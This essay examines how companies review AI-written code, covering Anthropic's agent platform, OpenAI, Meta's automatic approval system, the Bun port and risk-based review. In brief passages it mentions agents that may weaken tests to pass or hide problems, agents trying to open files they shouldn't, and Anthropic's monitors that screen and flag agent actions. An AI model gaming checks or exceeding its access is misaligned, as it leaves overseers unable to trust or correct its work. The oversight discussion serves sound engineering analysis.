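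An engineer who stops reading the code closely also stops correcting it, which may make her sessions look more successful by that measure. Most of the rise is probably real, since the models improved a great deal over those six months, but fewer corrections could reflect either better code or less careful review. Many employees at the company thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though there was no full consensus.

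Sometimes engineers can check the effect of a change without reading it. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. At ten minutes each, reading 800 fixes would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked overall, but it would not reveal a fix that hid a problem instead of solving it, or one that broke something else.

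### 30,000 agents and 50 cases a week

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents can hand work to other agents, so a single request from one engineer might account for dozens of them. If each engineer supervised only four agents, as in the earlier example, the platform would need 7,500 engineers on duty day and night, and no company would staff it that way.

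Anthropic uses online monitoring software to screen every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the agents made more than a billion decisions in one month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day.

A second system examines the agents' records afterward, partly to catch behavior that develops gradually or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People then review about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts. If that is right, the system examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and sends people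 about one in every one to two million.

Checking those 50 cases has a different purpose from reviewing code. The monitors look for agents that do something dangerous or unauthorized, so neither system is designed to stop an agent that sorts the invoice list by the wrong date. An engineer who reads the finished diff, in turn, may not know that the agent tried to open files it shouldn't have while writing it. A company needs both kinds of check, and the fact that people give very little attention to one doesn't imply that they give very little to the other.

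Like a reviewer's approval rate, the monitor's block rate doesn't by itself show how accurate it is. Anthropic would also have to publish how many planted violations the monitor catches and how many of its blocks were mistaken.

### What engineers hand over

The most detailed account of how Anthropic's staff supervise Claude is older than these figures. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code session records from that February and August. The best models available to staff at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

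Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. The survey used bands of 20 percentage points, so this answer doesn't distinguish somebody who delegated nothing from somebody who delegated 19 percent. Some respondents also took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, while others took it to mean that the work needed only a light check.

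The engineers often decided whether to delegate a task by how hard the result would be to check. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." Others delegated throwaway code or self-contained parts of a project. They kept most design decisions for themselves, along with anything that depended on knowledge of the organization. Choosing tasks this way limits an engineer's review load before any code exists, but it works only while there are enough tasks that take much longer to do than to check.

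Most people spent somewhat less time on the kinds of tasks where they used Claude, but some spent much more because they had to clean up and make sense of code they hadn't written. One person estimated that at least 70 percent of the job was now reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Another expected to be responsible one day for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes."

The session records suggest that engineers supervised Claude less while it worked. Between February and August 2025, the longest unbroken series of actions Claude took in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks became harder over the same period. Engineers therefore saw less of how the code was written and had more to work out when they reviewed it.

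### Losing the skill to check

Many of those interviewed worried about their skills. When they debugged by hand, they often read documentation and code that was irrelevant to the problem but helped them understand the whole system better. With Claude, they now go straight to the fault. One person who used to study every setting of a new tool now asks AI how to use it, and can no longer recall the details when talking with teammates.

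Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. One security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," like something a talented junior colleague might propose, and that it took experience to recognize the danger.

One engineer who wasn't worried admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to." That may be true of writing code, because people know at once when they can't write something and can relearn it, but it seems less true of review. A reviewer who can no longer recognize a dangerous design won't notice the loss, because the change looks fine to her. Some engineers occasionally work without Claude to stay in practice, even on problems they know it could solve.

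These are only worries, because Anthropic didn't test whether anyone's reviewing had become worse. In the company's later experiment, people who used an AI assistant to work with an unfamiliar library learned less from the task, which supports the worry about learning.

Review also used to spread knowledge between colleagues, and the staff study suggests that other ways of sharing knowledge may be weakening too. One employee sent 80 to 90 percent of questions to Claude instead of to teammates. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but accepted that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the people interviewed said that teamwork hadn't changed. But *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) later reported a similar complaint from the company's head of engineering.

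By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had written in an internal discussion about feeling unnecessary on days when everything worked, and on days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one person's remark, but it describes how understanding debt would feel to someone who has it.

### OpenAI and Google

*Harness engineering* (2026) describes a small OpenAI team that made human review optional. Over five months, the team built an internal test version of a product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the application, the tests and the documentation, about a million lines in all. The team began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Before coding agents, the median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week.

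Team members could review pull requests but didn't have to, and over time they left nearly all reviewing to agents. Codex checked its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised the code until the reviewing agents approved it.

Reading a million lines takes 2,174 hours at 460 lines an hour, the slowest pace at which participants in the eye-tracking experiment could finish a file. Three engineers could only just have read everything at that pace, each spending between six and seven hours on it every working day. The team later grew to seven, which would reduce this to about three hours each. The actual time would be higher because agents rewrote some lines more than once.

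OpenAI's engineers reasoned that when agents produce so much, a team loses less by fixing mistakes later than by making every change wait. That may well be right for an internal test version with few users, but it wouldn't hold for a payment system. The team also found that the code drifted. At one point, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, tidying up after the agents. They later gave much of this work to agents as well.

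In *Research acceleration*, an early September 2026 update on automating its research, OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. Each intervention takes some of an engineer's time, but it also shows her part of the work before it reaches review.

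Google says AI generates 75 percent of its new code. In October 2024, when the share was just over a quarter, chief executive Sundar Pichai said engineers reviewed and accepted the AI-generated code. This is a firmer commitment to human approval than OpenAI's team made, though approval doesn't guarantee a close reading.

Google's 75 percent may not be comparable to Anthropic's 80 percent either. In 2024, Google's researchers calculated AI's share of code by dividing the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by all the characters they typed or accepted. Anthropic counts lines that reach production. If an engineer accepts a long suggestion and deletes most of it before merging, Google's 2024 method counts the whole suggestion, while only the remaining lines could count in Anthropic's. Two companies could also report the same share of AI-written code even though their engineers read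 very different amounts of it, if one relies on autocomplete and the other on background agents.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun shows how large this difference can become. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code is built on it. In July 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. About 50 agent workflows did the work in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer in charge.

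Nobody could have read that much code in the time. These are the figures for one person, assuming that the Rust version is as long as the Zig one:

| Reading pace | Lines per hour | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's engineers before coding agents | 37 | 14,473 hours, or about 7 years of full-time work |
| Slowest pace for finishing a file in the eye-tracking experiment | 460 | 1,164 hours, or about 29 working weeks |
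| Pace needed to finish in 11 eight-hour days | 6,085 | 88 hours |

The last pace is about 100 lines a minute, without a break, for someone who is also running the agents. Reviewing 460 lines an hour for two hours a day, one person would have covered about 10,000 lines in the 11 days, or just under 2 percent of the total. Reading all of it in that time would have required 14 people doing nothing else, even at the faster of the two measured paces.

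A port, however, is easier than most work to check without reading the code. Somebody who asks for a new feature has to describe what it should do and may leave something out, as the engineer did with the invoice dates. In a port, the old program already defines what the new one should do. If the old version sorts by due date, the new one should too, and anyone can run both on the same data and compare the results.

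Bun's tests also suit this kind of work. Most are written in JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages Bun runs, and check its external behavior, so an engineer can use the same tests before and after a port from Zig to Rust. A port has little reason to change test files, so a reviewer looking for tests that an agent weakened to make them pass would have few edits to check.

The Rust compiler adds another check. It rejects code with certain memory errors that Zig's compiler would allow, except in sections the programmer marks as "unsafe," where the programmer is responsible for avoiding them. A port to Rust therefore gains less protection the more of its code is marked unsafe, and a close translation of the original may need many such sections.

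None of these checks catches every bug. Two versions can give the same results in every test but differ on an input that no test includes, or one might run out of memory only after a week of heavy use. The compiler doesn't check whether the code does what Bun is supposed to do. A successful port would show that one engineer can direct an enormous change when its correct behavior is already recorded, but not that he could accept half a million lines of new features in the same way.

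It is harder to assess how well people understand the new code. Sumner knew the old program better than anyone, and much of that knowledge still applies if the new one keeps its structure. A colleague who had never seen the Zig version would start with half a million lines that no person wrote. Agents can explain the code to either of them, but only Sumner would be likely to notice a wrong explanation.

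### How far to trust the companies' figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that sell the agents, which have a reason to emphasize speed. Anthropic's admission that human review has become a bottleneck is more credible than its output figures, because it reflects less well on the product. But the admission also helps make the case for automated review, which Anthropic sells too.

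The survey answers in the 2025 study also weren't anonymous, and people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to reply. About half of the respondents answered an open call on the company's internal chat. The rest answered direct messages, to which fewer than a third of recipients replied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers for the company's surveys of model use.

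Anthropic builds the newer index from internal records such as Slack messages, so it doesn't depend on what people remember. But Anthropic had its own models rate the work, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI. Outsiders also have no standard method for comparing Anthropic's 26 percent with a figure from OpenAI or Google.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is only partly public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

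According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own part in the research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, and in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output, which Anthropic thought somewhat high. The drop from eight to two looks like the narrowing that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases. But the three numbers measure different things over different periods, and progress also depends on computing power, so the drop can't be attributed to review.

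The same commentary reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, five months after Anthropic had named human review as a bottleneck. Review may slow the work without stopping it, or the company may have since found ways around it, such as having people read less. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Even reliable figures from these companies would be a doubtful guide for others. Their engineers get new models first, can run agents with little concern for cost, and can ask the people who built the model about its behavior. A bank or a hospital has none of these advantages, and it may also have old code with few tests, which makes an agent's mistakes harder to detect. Such an organization could buy the tools and reach the same share of AI-written code within a year or two, long before its tests and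 monitoring were good enough to compensate for its engineers reading less of the code.

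## Deciding which changes a person should read

When more changes arrive than an engineer can read closely, she can skim all of them or read some of them properly. Osmani thinks agents now produce so much code that people can no longer read every line. *Risk-based review* means spending reading time where it prevents the most expected harm. For any one change, the harm that reading prevents is

chance of a serious defect × cost of that defect × chance that reading catches it

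A change to how servers share memory may be very risky, but if its faults appear only under heavy load, an hour of load testing will probably prevent more harm than an hour of reading.

### Twenty changes in two hours

Suppose 20 changes arrive on a day when the engineer has 120 minutes for review. She could give each of them six minutes. Or she could sort them by risk and spend 24 minutes on each of four risky changes, three minutes on each of eight middling ones, and no time on eight routine ones. For illustration, assume that she catches 15 percent of serious defects in three minutes, 25 percent in six and 60 percent in 24. Costs are in hours of repair work:

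| Changes | Chance of a serious defect | Cost of the defect | Expected harm per change | Harm prevented, equal time | Harm prevented, sorted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 risky | 10% | 100 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| 8 middling | 4% | 50 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 8 routine | 1% | 10 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.2 hours | 0 hours |
| All 20 | | | | 14.2 hours | 26.4 hours |

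Sorting nearly doubles the harm she prevents, but only because the changes differ so much in expected harm. If all 20 carried the same expected harm, spending equal time on each would prevent about 40 percent more harm than sorting, because the first few minutes on a change catch the most defects per minute. With these catch rates, sorting prevents more harm than equal time when each risky change carries more than twice the expected harm of each of the others.

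She also has to put the changes in the right groups. If she mistakes one risky change for a routine one, and reads a routine one closely in its place, the harm prevented falls to 20.5 hours. With two such mistakes it falls to 14.5 hours, about the same as giving every change equal time, and with three it falls to 8.6. These mistakes are easy to make because a change that sounds routine, such as sorting an invoice list, can still lead the billing team to pursue the wrong customers.

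### Estimating the risk

Osmani suggests asking what happens if the change fails, how long the code will be used, and how many people need to understand it. A change to a settings file might get an automated check and a glance. A change to a payment system would get tests, two different AI reviewers, and a security check, and the person who owns the system would read it.

*Assay* (2026), a proposal for tracking evidence about AI-assisted code, uses a formula instead. Each module, or self-contained part of a program, gets the score

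½ × min(1, commits in the past 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that depend on it / 10)

A module with ten recent commits and two dependents scores 0.35. The score and the number of modules a change could affect determine which of four levels of checking the change gets. The lowest level requires only passing tests, and only the highest requires a person's approval. The paper claims only that the rule is explicit, is easy to compute, and requires more checking as risk rises. A tax calculation that nobody has edited for three months and that one other module uses would score just 0.05, although a mistake in it could be very expensive.

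Meta uses past changes to estimate the risk of new ones. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on changes that had caused severe faults for users, because they wanted to hold back a small share of changes that would contain a much larger share of the faults. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, far more than the twofold difference at which sorting becomes worthwhile. However, the other 40 percent of incident-causing changes would go unflagged.

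People disagree about which kinds of change are safe. Danjou would spot-check a refactor, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, and merge it if the tests pass. Meta's AI reviewer also treats refactoring as safe. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners on which changes they would accept without further explanation if the tests passed, and refactors showed the largest gap between human and AI authors. About 52 percent would probably accept a refactor from a person, and 20 percent would probably accept one from an AI. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and always came in the same order. Still, the reviewers' caution is reasonable, because an agent may be wrong when it says it hasn't changed any behavior, and existing tests may not cover what it changed by accident.

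### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has published the largest trial of risk-based review. Over one year, changes per developer at Meta rose 51 percent, the lines in each change roughly doubled, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. Meta's system, RADAR, decides which changes can merge without a person reading them.

An AI tool that works from a preset prompt can skip human review only if that prompt has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes. By default, each change must also be among the safest 20 percent by risk score, or the safest 50 percent if the prompt has a strong record. A language model then reads the code and sends anything suspicious to a person. People can still reject the change during a delay after approval. Code that falls under US financial reporting law always goes to a person.

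The default is stricter for changes by Meta's own engineers, and only the safest 5 percent qualify. An engineer whose change qualifies can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterward. If the change passes further checks, nobody has to review it.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. This is good evidence that Meta can pick out safe changes, but weak evidence that skipping human review does no harm, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway. A fair test would compare them with equally low-risk changes that people had read.

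Meta also loosened one threshold from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues see no sign that safety got worse, but they give one overall rate, not separate rates for before and after. According to a loosely worded footnote, experts who examined the incidents concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. If so, reading those changes would have been wasted effort, though it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

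The median change spent 35 percent less time in review than changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close fell by "over 330%," but a length of time can't fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long to close.

### Limits before the review

A cap on open work reduces the number of changes, which sorting doesn't do. Suppose the engineer may have four changes open at once, counting both running agents and finished work she hasn't judged. She can't start a fifth until she merges or discards one. If she reviews for two hours a day at ten minutes per change, her agents will finish about 12 changes a day, however fast they are, and her queue can't grow past four. The drawbacks are that agents sit idle, engineers may respond by asking for larger changes, and a spelling correction counts the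 same as a new tax calculation.

Few organizations have published such caps. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a June comparison of open-source policies, found no rate limits or volume caps in its sample. By September, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) had found one at Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent project, which asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open. Meta limits each preset prompt to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. None of these sources measures how the limits affected review time or defects.

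Reviewing the plan before the run catches a different kind of mistake. If the agent writes down what it intends to do first, a wrong choice such as "sort by issue date" takes up one line, and the engineer can correct it before the agent builds on it. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading code. He puts his effort into detailed plans and relies on an automated check before each merge. Osmani points out that Chen has no large team or decade-old system to protect. Engineers also can't tell from a plan whether the agent followed it, so a person or an automated check still has to examine the result.

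Limiting the size of changes makes each one easier to read. At 460 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 65 minutes to read 500 lines and 13 minutes to read 100. In the survey of practitioners, 51 percent said they would put off or skip a very large AI-written pull request that the author hadn't divided clearly. But splitting a 500-line change into five leaves the same amount of code to read, and if the engineer needs 2.5 minutes to recall what each change is for, it adds ten minutes. She may also miss a fault that arises only when two of the pieces run together. Size is also a poor guide to risk, since a renaming that touches 2,000 lines may be safer than a one-line change to who can see customers' invoices.

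### Owners, audits and senior approval

Before reviewing an AI-written change, 42% of the surveyed practitioners wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Naming an owner makes it harder to assume that somebody else read the code. The rule takes almost no effort, but an owner can sign off on a change without reading it. Owners have more reason to read a change if they will be called when it fails at night. Meta requires engineers who use RADAR for their own changes to belong to a team with an on-call rotation.

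A team can have someone closely read a random sample of the unread changes to check whether they were safe, since an owner's name doesn't show that. If the engineer leaves eight changes a day unread, 160 accumulate in 20 working days. Auditing one in ten, at 24 minutes each, takes about six and a half hours. If 1 percent of the unread changes have a serious defect, as she assumed, the audit has only a 9 percent chance of finding one. If the true share is 10 percent because she keeps misjudging the risk, the chance is 63 percent in the first month and 86 percent over two.

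So an audit of one engineer's changes can show that the sorting is failing badly, but not that it is slightly faulty. A company with 50 such engineers would audit 800 changes a month and find about five defects if the defect rate were 1 percent, or ten if it were 2 percent. The audited changes have to be chosen at random, because an auditor who reads only those with the highest risk scores can't discover risky changes that were scored too low. If the audit happens after the merge, some defects will already have reached users. A busy team may also keep postponing these audits, since they don't hold up any merges.

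After the outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon required engineers to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the rules covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Internal documents described the requirements as "controlled friction," according to NDTV.

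The Financial Times had reported a different rule, under which senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and in its own statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. The reset is consistent with that denial if it applied to sensitive systems regardless of who or what wrote the code. A rule based on a system's sensitivity also follows risk more closely than one based on AI use. None of these accounts covers whether the reset reduced outages or how much it slowed engineers down.

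Approval rules can create a new queue. If ten engineers each send one sensitive change a day and each change takes 24 minutes to read, senior staff spend four hours a day reading them. Danjou says most teams trust only one or two senior engineers to approve changes in certain areas. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected to an earlier peer review rule at Amazon's cloud business, arguing that Amazon had been laying off the people it would need. That may overstate the loss of reviewers, since Roytburg reports that most of the 14,000 jobs Amazon cut in October 2025 were held by middle managers.

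### Open-source projects that turn changes away

Open-source maintainers can refuse changes from strangers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a November study of AI-assisted security fixes, lists several projects that do. Flue and the drawing tool tldraw reportedly close outside pull requests automatically and ask people to describe their ideas instead. The web browser Ladybird announced that it would stop accepting public pull requests. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue the maintainers have already accepted. According to the study, AI may not be the only reason for the restrictions, but PocketBase, which makes database software, blames AI spam for its temporary rule that only existing collaborators can open pull requests.

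Most written policies are milder. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74 percent required human involvement. *We Permit the Use of AI* found that closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure against low-quality AI submissions, at 48.4 percent.

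The same pressure affects security reports. On 1 February 2026, Daniel Stenberg closed the program that paid people for reporting security flaws in curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Reports had risen to about eight times the normal rate. Historically, more than 15 percent of reports had proved valid, but maintainers could confirm none of the AI-generated ones.

Researchers have measured few of the effects of these restrictions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites research in which projects with AI policies had more disclosure and more discussion during review, but attentive maintainers may simply be more likely to write policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Stricter maintainers or worse submissions could explain the difference.

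A project that turns strangers away loses little code at first. In an older study of popular GitHub projects, casual contributors were 49 percent of contributors but wrote under 2 percent of commits. The larger loss may come later, if people who would have become maintainers never get started. A company can't turn away its own engineers, but it could copy Ghostty and have people agree on a task before an agent starts it.

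### Do limits waste the agents' speed?

Every limit on agents gives up some of the speed that makes them attractive. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a product executive at Gearset, which sells software delivery tools, argues against slowing agents down. He writes that if a team goes from ten changes to 40, its controls have to grow without a matching increase in staff.

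Osmani replies that skipping review without good tests only defers the work "at a higher price." He cites March 2026 data from Faros on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243 percent and merges without any review rose by 31 percent. Faros sells tools for this problem, and the data don't show that the unreviewed merges caused the incidents. The rise in incidents also looks unusual compared with the flat revert rates at the company with the doubling mandate.

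Either side can be right, depending on the change. In the example with 20 changes, spending six minutes reading a routine change prevents an average of 1.5 minutes of repair work, so the engineer should leave it unread. Spending three minutes on a middling change prevents 18 minutes of repairs, and spending 24 minutes on a risky one prevents six hours. If all the reading that saves more time than it takes doesn't fit into two hours, she should review for longer or start fewer agents.

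Starting fewer agents also prevents or delays useful changes. An unread middling change causes two hours of expected harm, but if it is worth a full day's work to the company, merging it unread is still better than never writing it. A cap on agents therefore does the least damage when it prevents changes of little value or delays ones that can wait until tomorrow. These estimates leave out understanding debt, which strengthens the case for reading.

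Engineers will resist any cap if their managers reward them for the number of changes they merge. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an internal memo in October that favors judging engineers by long-term outcomes. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, but says Amazon has found that they correlate well with the results that matter.

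### Answering for code nobody read

Osmani says whoever merges a change owns it, even if an AI reviewer approved it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher argues that if machines can't be accountable, people need to be able to understand what machines produce. He also considers another possibility from the textile industry, where the factory as a whole became responsible for bad cloth once factories replaced individual weavers.

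An engineer can answer for a change she didn't read if she can explain how changes are checked and why she thought that was enough, just as a factory manager can answer for cloth she never inspected. The engineer should be able to say why she judged the risk to be low, which checks the change passed, and how quickly the team could undo it. Her explanation is poor if she never audited any unread changes or had reason to doubt that this one was routine.

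An engineer can't vouch for code she hasn't read, so the record should show that the change merged on its tests alone and name the person who set the rule allowing this. If her manager expects 40 approvals a day and allows two hours for them, she has little choice about which changes to leave unread, and the manager should be responsible for them.

Before leaving code unread, the company should also make sure it has someone who can repair the damage if the code is wrong. If an unread change sorts invoices by the wrong date, someone has to find the fault and correct the customers' bills, even if the engineer had a good reason for not reading it.
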